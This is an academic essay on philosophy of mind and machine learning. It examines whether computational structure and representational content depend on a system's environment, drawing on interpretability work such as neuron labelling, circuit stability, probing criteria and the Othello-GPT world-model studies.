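On Burge's view, the first copy computes a difference in brightness and the second a difference in loudness, so a theory of how the robots see and hear should classify them separately. Peacocke would accept both content-involving descriptions and add that the copies share a formal one. Segal would look for a content that the two states share, as he did with shadows and cracks. "The first input exceeds the second by 0.6" would qualify, though it mentions neither light nor sound. For Egan, the copies compute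 the same function, which we gloss in two ways.

The two copies are duplicates only if we leave out the camera and the microphones. If we count these sensors as part of each system, the systems differ internally, and an internalist can say that their states represent different things. The depth network and its half-scale copy are a harder case for the internalist because even their photographs are the same.

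### A component that could see or hear

Davies's visex and audex are a more elaborate version of this pair. In the version Shagrir discusses, the visex computes depth from retinal disparity and the audex computes some property of sounds.

Davies, unlike Egan, counted the two components as computationally different. He argued that a theory of the visex generalises over visexes as parts of a visual system, and a theory of the audex over audexes as parts of an auditory system. Davies and Egan agree about the physics, the formal description and the fact that the contents differ. They disagree only about whether a computational theory should classify the components by form or by content, which is hard to settle by examining the creatures.

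Engineers sometimes do something similar when they train a network on photographs and then, usually after some further training, run it on spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. To predict whether the early layers will be useful for sound, an engineer needs to know what function they compute, whereas explaining why the network confuses two birds requires knowing that the spectrograms show birdsong. Classifying the computation by its function and classifying it by what its inputs represent both seem legitimate, so it isn't obvious that anyone has to choose between them.

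Richmond's *Computational Externalism* separates this dispute about classification from one about structure. Davies and Egan assume we know which function a component computes, and ask how to classify components that compute it. Structural externalism, as Richmond calls it, is the bolder claim that the environment helps determine which function a component computes. Richmond knows of only four philosophers who have endorsed it, including Shagrir. Most others reject it because computational structure is a kind of causal structure, and a component's causal structure seems to be entirely inside it.

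### Where to divide the voltages

Shagrir's argument for the bolder claim uses an electronic device with two gates. Both gates receive the same two inputs, and each emits one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage counts as low under 2.5 volts, middle between 2.5 and 5, and high over 5. The gates behave as follows.

| Inputs | First gate emits | Second gate emits |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | low | low |
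| At least one middle, neither high | middle | middle |
| Exactly one high | middle | high |
| Both high | high | middle |

To describe the device in 0s and 1s, we have to decide which voltages count as which. If we divide them at 5 volts, so that only high voltages count as 1, the first gate is an AND gate, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1. The second is an XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together their outputs form a two-digit binary number equal to the sum of the inputs. For example, 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2.

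If we divide the voltages at 2.5 instead, middle voltages also count as 1. Both gates are then OR gates, which output 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device doesn't add.

Suppose the inputs are 7 and 4 volts, and the gates emit 3 and 8. If voltages above 5 count as 1 and those below count as 0, the circuit is an adder that received 1 and 0 and correctly returned 01. If the threshold is 2.5 volts instead, the circuit is a pair of OR gates that received 1 and 1 and correctly returned 1 and 1. An adder that received 1 and 1 should have returned 10.

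Shagrir rejects the reply that the device really computes the three-valued function in the table, with the adder and the OR gates as just coarser versions of it, because cognitive scientists don't classify systems so finely. Suppose one of Mary's neurons has a middle state that Paul's corresponding neuron lacks, and this makes no difference to how either of them computes depth. A vision scientist would give both visual systems the same computational description. If she had to consider every structure that their neurons happen to implement, she might find that no two people's visual systems were alike, and she couldn't generalise. Shagrir adds that a device could implement its second structure in a different physical property, such as the temperature of its gates, and then there might be no finer function from which to derive both.

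So something has to determine which structure counts, and Shagrir argues by elimination that it is content. The physical facts about the device support both divisions, and so do the continuous quantities that sensors deliver. But if a neuron fires below 5 millivolts when a green object is present and above 5 when a red one is, that is a reason to divide its activity at 5. The division depends only on which levels of activity go with the same class of things, since replacing green and red objects with round and rectangular ones would give the same result. Shagrir calls such features *formal content*.

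His verdict on the visex and audex therefore depends on where the relevant division between voltages falls in each creature. If it falls in the same place in both, he agrees with Egan that the components are computationally the same. But if the division between two levels of light falls at 5 millivolts in the visex, and the division between two levels of sound falls at 2.5 millivolts in the audex, the same neural gate could be an AND gate in the visex and an OR gate in the audex.

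This is also a problem for internalists who explain content by conceptual role. If a state's content helps determine its computational role, we can't define its content as that role.

The reply about the three-valued function is stronger when we apply it to an artificial network. Engineers have already settled how the chip's voltages encode numbers, and the weights then specify a function on those numbers without anyone dividing activations into classes. But researchers do divide them when they describe a unit in words. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) tests its theory in simulations that count a neuron as active for the top 5 per cent of its activations and inactive for the rest. The choice of threshold can change the description. A unit that adds two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, is an AND gate if we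 count it as active above 1.5 and an OR gate if we count it as active above 0.5. Egan could accept this and say that the threshold belongs to our summary of the network, while the addition belongs to the theory proper.

### Monkeys with a new kind of cone

Richmond argues for structural externalism without relying on any theory of content. He thinks toy devices can't establish what cognitive scientists mean by computation, so he uses one only to illustrate the argument.

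His toy visual system has two input nodes. Node A responds to light with a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, and node B to infrared light of about 900 nanometres. A excites an output node and B inhibits it. The output node fires if its total input is above zero. But the creature's cornea blocks infrared light, so B is never active. We would naturally say that the output node just responds to A.

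Then the creature evolves a cornea that lets infrared light through, and the output node now fires only when A/2 − B is above zero. Under light that now drives A to 1 and B to 0.8, the node receives −0.3 and stays silent, whereas under the same light before, it received 0.5 and fired. The circuit behind the cornea hasn't changed, but our description of what it computes now includes B.

Richmond's real example is colour vision, which depends on comparing the responses of different kinds of cone cell in the retina. Male squirrel monkeys have two kinds of cone and are dichromats, so a mixture of two lights can match any colour they see. Some females have a third kind and are trichromats, so they need three lights. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected the retinas of adult males with a virus that carried the gene for another light-sensitive pigment. The monkeys became trichromats soon after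 enough of their cones were producing the pigment.

Most neuroscientists who discuss the experiment think this happened too quickly for the retina to have rewired itself, and the monkeys were well past the age when their brains were most plastic. Richmond grants that the evidence isn't conclusive.

Chang, Breuninger and Euler proposed in 2013 how the old wiring could compare colours. Some cells in the retina receive excitation from one cone and inhibition from the cones around it. When all these cones have the same pigment, M, the cell compares the brightness at the centre with the brightness nearby, which helps the animal to see shapes. To use invented numbers, if an evenly lit patch drives every M cone to 0.4, the cell gets 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If the central cone and half of the surrounding ones acquire the pigment L instead, the cell begins to compare colours without any change in its connections.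 Suppose the same light drives L cones to 0.8. The surrounding cones then average 0.6, so the cell gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is half the difference between the L and M responses.

Neitz and Neitz (2011) proposed instead that these cells originally compared M cones with a third kind, S. Once L cones appeared, they suggested, some of the cells began to compute M − (S + L) and others L − (S + M). In both proposals, the wiring stayed the same but the computation changed.

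Richmond then asks what could explain the change. An internalist can point to the new cones, but a new kind of cone doesn't always change the computation. Its pigment might be almost the same as an existing one, or it might feed only a circuit that keeps track of day and night. Even a cone that has a distinctive pigment and feeds the colour circuits isn't enough, since many women have four or five kinds of cone and appear to perform the same colour computations as everyone else. The internalist could also say that the monkeys have become trichromats, but the definition of a trichromat refers to lights in the environment. Citing new patterns of neural activity doesn't help either, because closing one's eyes also changes those. An externalist can simply say that the monkeys can now use differences in the world that they couldn't use before, and that a computational description has to explain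 how.

However, the injection changes the monkey's retina, so the monkey isn't an internal duplicate of its earlier self. Richmond's case therefore doesn't refute the claim that internal duplicates always compute the same thing. He accepts this but thinks that claim is the wrong one to argue about, and he distinguishes two principles to explain why. According to *Narrow Externalism*, a system's current environment helps to determine its computational structure. According to *Broad Externalism*, every environment of interest to cognitive science helps to determine it, whether or not the system is there now. On the broad principle, a system's structure stays the same when we move it, so internal duplicates always compute the same thing, but we still have to mention environments to say what the structure is. He finds the broad principle more plausible because scientists want one theory that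 predicts how a system will respond to any stimulus.

The one-unit network also illustrates this. Let x₁ and x₂ be the red and green values of a single pixel. With a black-and-white camera the two values are always equal, so the unit's activation is always 0. If we install a colour camera and point it at a tomato, the inputs may be 0.9 and 0.3, and the activation is then 0.6. Most engineers would say that the unit computed max(0, red − green) all along, even when its two inputs were always equal.

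Richmond considers the equivalent reply about the monkeys, that they were already subtracting M from M before the injection. He doesn't rule this out, but he knows of no scientist who describes dichromats this way. That seems fair for neuroscience, where people use "computation" for the parts of the causal structure that explain how an animal copes with its surroundings. But a network has a complete formal description that includes the idle subtraction, and it is odd to say that this description became true only when the colour camera arrived. Structural externalism is more convincing as a claim about the shorter description that interpretability researchers want, which includes only the parts that affect the output. We can't choose those parts without considering which inputs the network will receive.

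Richmond draws this conclusion for explainable AI, the effort to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible. He says that researchers must study a network's training data, test data and the data it will meet in use, because these help determine which parts of the network count as its computational structure. They can't conclude that a language model uses a model of the world just by examining its vectors, because the supposed world model would also have to bear on the tasks the language model performs in its environment. Researchers must also decide which tasks and datasets count, and Richmond suggests that the answer may depend on what they want to explain or on what matters to the people the system affects.

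He also suggests that externalism would explain why networks are often so hard to interpret even though we can read every weight. Their size explains this at least as well. The network that adds on a circle is small, and researchers worked out its algorithm by studying its internals. But they also knew what its tokens stood for and which task it had learned, so they didn't interpret it from the weights alone.

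### Labels that change with the data

A dataset can act like the cornea in Richmond's toy system. Researchers who study a network using only black-and-white photographs will conclude that the red-minus-green unit does nothing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes a version of this problem in automated interpretation, where one language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and then describes the feature. The text collection determines which features researchers can score.

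In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) summarises the result, some neurons looked interpretable when researchers examined only the inputs from one dataset that activated them most, but seemed to be doing something completely different on another dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the fact that ordinary text collections contain only a small part of the sentences possible in English. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends choosing datasets carefully or confirming explanations on several.

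This may show only that researchers had seen part of what a neuron responds to, not that its content varies with its environment. Suppose a unit responds to anything red. In a set of photographs from a fire station, 30 per cent show a fire engine, 1 per cent show a tomato and nothing else is red. If the researchers' list of possible labels includes "fire engine" and "tomato" but not "red", "fire engine" will match the unit on 99 per cent of the photographs and "tomato" on 70 per cent. If they repeat the study at a greengrocer's where the proportions are reversed, "tomato" will be the better match by the same margin. Once they add "red" to the list, it will be the best match in both places. The two earlier labels differed because each was based on partial evidence.

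More photographs from the fire station wouldn't have helped. Yan and colleagues prove a result that shows why. Suppose researchers test each of C possible labels on n randomly chosen images, and measure how often the label agrees with the neuron. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured rate is within

r = √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, and with a million images it is about 0.0023. But the "true rate" is the rate in the population of images from which the researchers took their sample. A million photographs from the fire station would establish very precisely that "fire engine" is the best label *there*.

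Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a neuron's label is by repeatedly resampling one set of images and labelling the neuron each time. They then report a set of likely labels instead of a single one. When they did this 100 times for neurons in an image classifier, the labelling method NetDissect gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect. The guarantee that the set contains the right label assumes that each neuron has one "desired concept" that matches it better than the others on the list, so any variation counts as error in estimating that concept. Resampling is a good way to find out whether the sample was too small, but it can't show what would happen at the greengrocer's.

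Researchers can also misread a unit by looking at the wrong part of the input. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out that image models mix information from across the picture, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be what activates it. One feature might appear to respond to an open mouth, but when they traced which patches caused the activation, they found that it also required eyes and a nose, and called it a "roaring face" feature. This too was a case of partial evidence, since the feature itself had not changed.

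*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels hold across languages, scripts and wordings. It includes Serbian, which is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. If a feature responds to a sentence in one alphabet but not in the other, the difference can't be due to the language, the wording or the meaning.

### Circuits that change with the data

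Similar questions arise about circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples that stand for a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average index of about 0.80 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 89. Circuits overlapped less when the researchers resampled the data at random, and those circuits also reproduced the full model's behaviour less well.

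Some of this instability comes from the methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took four samples of 1,000 examples from a larger set and compared the circuits found from each. A new method gave more consistent circuits than an existing one, and its circuits matched the model's behaviour about as closely. But prompts with different sentence templates still activated different circuits, which the study treats as distinct and recommends looking for separately.

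Here the variation does seem to belong to the network. It fits Richmond's claim that the inputs determine which parts of a system carry out the computation, but it doesn't imply that the computation is different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied how common the tokens in the prompts were and found structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation, so counting each circuit as a separate mechanism would have given too high a number.

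A feature's effect on later processing can also vary. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many different contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens. They found that a feature can have a clear description and affect the output without providing a stable direction for steering. If use helps to determine content, this might be a reason to say that the feature's content changes with context. But context changes the feature's later effects through the rest of the network's activations, which are internal, so an internalist can accept such changes as easily as an externalist can.

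None of these results shows that content is wide. With fixed weights, a unit's activation is a fixed function of the network's whole input, and a new dataset only tests that function on new inputs. Showing that content is wide would require comparing two copies of the network that receive the same inputs from different sources, as in the half-scale world or with the camera and the microphones. Researchers who swap one collection of text or photographs for another change the inputs, and the new inputs still come from our world.

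### What counts as a duplicate

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think that whether content depends on the environment may vary from system to system. The classic arguments for externalism rely on contingent facts about how people use language, such as their willingness to accept correction from experts. In a community where nobody accepted such correction, and where the history of a name did not affect whom it named, the content of words might be narrow. So even if the externalist arguments succeed for English speakers, they may not apply to a given network.

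Cappelen and Dever also doubt that we know what an internal duplicate of an AI system is. They ask whether two copies of a network are duplicates if one runs on a more powerful computer. They are duplicates on a formal description that leaves out timing. But if the copies control robots, the slower one may brake too late, and we would have to mention the difference in speed to explain the collision.

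Their other example is a system that regularly consults outside tools such as a database. Suppose two copies of a language model answer enquiries, one for a library and one for a builders' merchant. Both receive the question "Is item 4471 available?" and go through the same hidden states before requesting record 4471. In the library's database, 4471 is a book, and in the merchant's it is a box of tiles. If the database is outside the system, the two copies are duplicates whose requests refer to different things, which supports the externalist. If it is part of the system, the two aren't duplicates, and an internalist can explain the difference by what is inside them.

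Philosophers disagree about whether a notebook that someone constantly relies on could be part of their mind, but the skin at least gives them a place to start when drawing a person's boundary. The two copies of the network have no boundary that obvious. We could draw it around the file of weights, which would make the copies duplicates by definition, but this would leave out much of what the whole system uses to answer a question.

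## Do correlation and use fix what a state represents?

To show what a state in a network represents, interpretability researchers mostly offer evidence that it correlates with some property and that the rest of the network uses it. Vision scientists support their claims about edge detectors and face cells in much the same way, so it seems fair to apply the same standard of evidence to networks and brains. But a state that correlates with one property usually correlates with several others, and its effects may fit several of them equally well.

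### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns each into an experiment. She considers a system performing a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that one part of the system, such as a layer, produces across those inputs. The pattern represents a property if it meets these criteria:

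- *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations on a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

To test for Information, a researcher trains a probe and checks it on inputs left out of its training. Call the property Z and the activation vector h. The information that h carries about Z is

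I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we look at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. Suppose Z is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the two are equally common. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about Z.

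To show that a network uses information about Z, a researcher has to intervene. They reduce that information, leave other information roughly as it was, and check whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. After "the man with the children", a language model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the model was using the subject's number, removing that information should move these probabilities towards 50 per cent each. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was", its output has changed, but not in a way that suggests it was using number.

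Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite kind of intervention, one that corrects a mistake. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If one of its hidden states represents "waltzes" as a verb, pushing that state towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. A layer that carried no information about parts of speech couldn't misrepresent them in this way.

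### Removing one property and nothing else

These interventions are difficult because we don't know how the later layers decode the information. Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways those layers might decode it. An intervention that removes a property should make the predictions of every plausible, successful probe for that property less certain. It should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, a requirement she calls the control condition.

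She applies this standard to Iterative Null Space Projection. A researcher trains a linear probe, deletes from every hidden state the components that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. She first objects that the method can leave information behind, because later layers may be nonlinear. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the property is present when they are equal. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the two numbers, so after training on these states it gives even odds for every one. The method would therefore delete nothing, but a later layer could recover the property perfectly by multiplying the two numbers.

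The method can also delete too much. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and the target property corresponds to the first number. A probe for another property projects the state onto the direction (0.8, 0.6), which gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. After the method sets the first number to zero, the state is (0, 1) and the projection falls to 0.6. If the output then gets worse, we can't tell which property was responsible. Harding points out that the method leaves linear probes completely uncertain about the target, whereas her test requires only that they become less certain, so a smaller change might be enough. She suggests adjusting the state gradually while penalising any change in the other probes' predictions.

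Researchers often copy in a hidden state from a second input that differs from the first only in the property of interest, instead of deleting anything. Harding objects that this assumes the network represented the second input correctly, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

### An edge detector that measures curvature

In *Network Model of Shape-from-Shading* (1988), Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski gave an early demonstration that a unit's tuning can mislead us about what it represents. They trained a small network to estimate a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. The training images showed smoothly curved surfaces and contained no bars or outlines. Yet when Lehky and Sejnowski tested the hidden units with bars of light, as a physiologist would test cells in the visual cortex, many responded like cells that are usually taken to be edge or bar detectors.

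A made-up unit shows how this can happen. It takes the brightness of three neighbouring points and computes

r = 2b₂ − b₁ − b₃.

A white bar on a black background has brightnesses 0, 1, 0 and gives r = 2, the highest possible value. A physiologist would call the unit a bar detector. A cylinder lit from the front is brightest along the middle and darker towards the sides. A gently curved cylinder might have brightnesses 0.8, 1, 0.8, giving r = 0.4, and a more tightly curved one 0.6, 1, 0.6, giving r = 0.8. If later units use r to estimate curvature, then the unit's upstream tuning suggests that it represents bars, but its downstream effect suggests that it represents curvature.

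Physiologists call the region and pattern of stimulation that drive a cell its receptive field. Lehky and Sejnowski introduced the term *projective field* for a unit's connections to later units, and argued that we need to know both fields to understand what the unit does.

Harding's criteria favour curvature here. None of the images in the task contains a bar, so the activations carry no information about bars within it. And if a researcher reduced the information about curvature, the network's estimates should get worse. But this result depends on the task. If engineers also trained the network on photographs of railings, and it used the same unit to count them, the criteria would support bars as much as curvature. The criteria also don't exclude the more modest content "the middle point is this much brighter than its neighbours", with later units inferring the curvature from that.

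The cells in our visual cortex that respond to bars could therefore be representing curvature or detecting edges. To decide between the two, we would have to know what other cells do with their signals.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four occupied at the start. The researchers never gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

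Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained the model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, while a small nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board, since the moves determine it. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, which somewhat eases this worry. But training might only have put the moves into a form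 from which the probe can compute the board more easily.

The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the probe reported a board with one square changed, say with a black disc at E6 instead of a white one. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

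This comes close to meeting all three of Harding's criteria. The hidden states carry information about the board, and the network uses it. The intervention also made the network's predictions wrong for the actual game, in the way we would expect if its hidden states misrepresented E6. A fuller test would find a mistake that the network makes on its own and correct it.

### Black or mine

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"), whatever its colour. These are the accuracies they report, each at the best layer:

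| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess the commonest state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe's accuracy of 75 per cent is about what we would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest. Roughly 53 per cent of squares are empty, and guessing is right for half of the other 47 per cent, which gives 76.5 per cent. So the probe apparently found almost no information about colour.

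Iterative Null Space Projection failed above for the same reason. We can code a disc as 1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and the current player as 1 if black and −1 if white. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, 1 for black and −1 for white. The network may well carry both numbers, but a linear probe can't multiply them.

With the simpler reading, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the hidden states at each layer. Their method averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.723 for the baseline.

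Describing the network's states as "mine" and "yours" gives the same information as describing them as "black" and "white", provided we keep track of whose turn it is, so the black-and-white description isn't clearly a mistake. The interventions don't favour either reading by much, since changing E6 from "yours" to "mine" on black's turn *is* changing it from white to black. The main reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" is simplicity. One vector has the same effect on every turn, whereas on the black-and-white reading we would have to reverse it after each move. The network predicts moves for both sides, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and the rule for legal moves is the same for both players if we state it in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found some components that gather information only from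 the current player's moves and others that use only the opponent's.

They take the episode as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network, and they don't think simplicity is a perfectly objective guide. A network that computes gravitational force might have a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of squared distance. Egan would expect this sort of choice. A realist about content has to say that at most one description is right, and then find a case in which the state is accurate under one description and inaccurate under the other.

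In Othello, a player who has no legal move misses a turn, so the colours don't always alternate. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" by counting moves, with black as the current player on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. After a missed turn, the count gives the wrong player. So "mine" could mean that a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, or to the player whose turn it would be if nobody had missed one. A researcher could check which of these the hidden states track after a missed turn, and which one the predicted moves depend on.

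Probe scores also need a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. The useful number is the fraction of the gap that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so the ceiling on a probe's accuracy is 100 per cent. With the 61.8 per cent from guessing as the floor, the linear probe for colour covers 0.35 of the gap and the one for "mine" covers 0.99. If the floor also takes into account which squares have been played, it rises to about 76.5 per cent and the colour probe covers none of the gap. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, including the claim about Othello, against floors computed from the input text. Some claims held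 up, but the text largely explained others.

### What later studies of Othello found

Several studies support the view that the network's hidden states represent the Othello board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer version of the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout, and that the board features they learned were very similar.

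Researchers have also asked how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network uses many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for neurons that follow such rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested one specific set of rules for flipping discs and found mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Even if the network does use many local rules, they can still produce a state that tracks the board, though the tracking is more likely to fail in unusual positions.

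The network seems to use something besides the board state. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, it often identifies all the legal moves before the layer where their probes get the whole board right. It may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It still seems to use the board state too, because changing that state late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against a baseline of 1.988.

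Work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues raises more serious doubts. They studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which are far fewer and less varied than the random ones. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), this network may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when somebody replaces a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds that the network's model of the board is especially fragile for different boards that allow the same next moves. The paper attributes this to training, which directly encourages only distinctions that help predict the next token.

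Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original network and found that the probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation. They left it to future work to test whether changing the hidden states accordingly would make the network play illegal moves. The hidden states therefore meet the Information criterion for rule violations, but nobody has yet shown that they meet the Use criterion.

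The same gap affects claims about maps. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors their probes had learned for each square, and the vectors for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in something like a bent grid. The grid seems to correspond structurally to the board, but Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that relations among vehicles represent relations among things only if some operation in the network exploits them. A transformer has operations that could do this, because its attention heads compare vectors with each other, but we would still need to show that they exploit the distances in this grid.

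### Cat or cat-like texture

Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active for cats and also for a sofa with a furry cover. We want to count its response to the sofa as an error, but if a state represents whatever regularly activates it, the unit represents *cats or furry sofas* and is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor used it against theories that ground content in correlation. Burge's example of shadows and cracks raises the same problem.

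Another possibility is that the unit represents cat-like *texture*, which is present in both cases. This is quite plausible. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified them by shape, but standard image classifiers mostly used texture.

If every cat in the training photographs has a cat-like texture and nothing else does, a probe for cats and a probe for the texture will have the same labels and will be identical. Pictures that separate texture from shape, like those Geirhos and colleagues made, can help distinguish the two descriptions. If a unit is active for the texture on any shape, and never for the cat shape alone, "texture" better describes what activates it. Someone could still argue that the unit represents cats and that many of its responses are errors.

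The later layers can also help us determine what a state represents. Let T be the activation of our unit and S the activation of another unit that responds to cat-like shapes, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the network outputs "cat" when T + S is greater than 1.5. Then neither unit is enough alone, and it makes sense to say that T represents the texture, which the network combines with information about shape. Suppose instead that the network outputs "cat" whenever T is greater than 0.5. Then T plays the role we would expect of a state that represents cats. But we could also say that this network detects the texture and then always makes a risky inference from texture to cat.

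The test for misrepresentation doesn't determine which of these descriptions is correct. When the network classifies the sofa as a cat, a researcher can reduce T and the output will improve. This corrects an error if T represents cats, but if T represents texture, then T was accurate and she has introduced an error that offsets a bad inference later in the network. To run the test, she must first choose a property and supply its true labels, so the test can show that T misrepresents cats only if we already accept that T is about cats. Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to make content determinate. She allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents when we can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

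The network's errors count against some candidates for what T represents. If T represented cats or furry sofas, T would not be in error when the network is shown the sofa, and there would be no good reason for the output "cat". The disjunction also doesn't help predict how the unit will respond to a furry hat. Some philosophers would also appeal to the unit's selected function, since training kept the unit for its effects on pictures of cats and not of sofas.

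### Objects, pixels and tokens

Suppose we decide that the unit represents cats and not textures. A cat reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixels, and the pixels activate the unit. The unit correlates with cats only because it correlates with the pixel patterns that cats produce. Why say that it represents the distal object, the cat, and not the proximal pattern of pixels?

We can separate cats from textures with carefully made pictures, but we can't separate cats from pixels. A cat can affect the network only through the pixels, so two identical pictures will produce the same activation whether or not there was a cat in front of the camera. For the same reason, a researcher can't reduce a hidden state's information about cats without also reducing its information about the pixel patterns that go with them. This makes the control condition, which was hard to meet for textures,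 impossible to meet for pixels.

Constancy gives some reason to prefer the distal content. A black cat asleep and a white cat jumping produce very different pixel patterns. If the unit is active for both, its proximal content would have to be an enormous list of patterns that have little in common except that cats produce them. A defender of proximal content could include every pattern that activates the unit, but then the unit could never misrepresent anything, because whatever activated it would be on the list. Limiting the list to patterns that cats usually produce would allow for error, but it would define the proximal content by reference to cats.

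In Othello, we know exactly what the proximal and distal candidates are. A hidden state might represent that the tokens so far form one of a certain set of sequences (proximal), or that there is a black disc on E6 (distal). The interventions with unreachable boards help us choose between these readings. No legal sequence of tokens leads to such a board, so on the proximal reading the altered state would have no legal sequence to represent. Yet the network predicted the right moves for these boards almost perfectly, which is much easier to explain if its hidden states specify the contents of individual squares.

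The evidence from the championship network, by contrast, favors a more proximal reading. If two openings lead to the same board but the network predicts different legal moves after each, its hidden states depend on the order of the tokens in a way that the board doesn't. And a network that tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves may partly represent which tokens can come next. So the same kinds of test can support a more distal reading of one network and a more proximal reading of another, even when both play the same game.

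But these tests don't connect the hidden states to any particular physical board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for the rules that link the tokens to the game, including the convention that assigns each token to a square. Othello's starting position looks the same if we turn the board 180 degrees. A club could label its squares from the opposite corner, so that its C5 is our F4. The same lists of moves would be legal for the club as for us, and a copy of Othello-GPT would work perfectly for its players. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on their copy as on ours. Only the convention determines whether a hidden state concerns the square we call C5 or the one we call F4.

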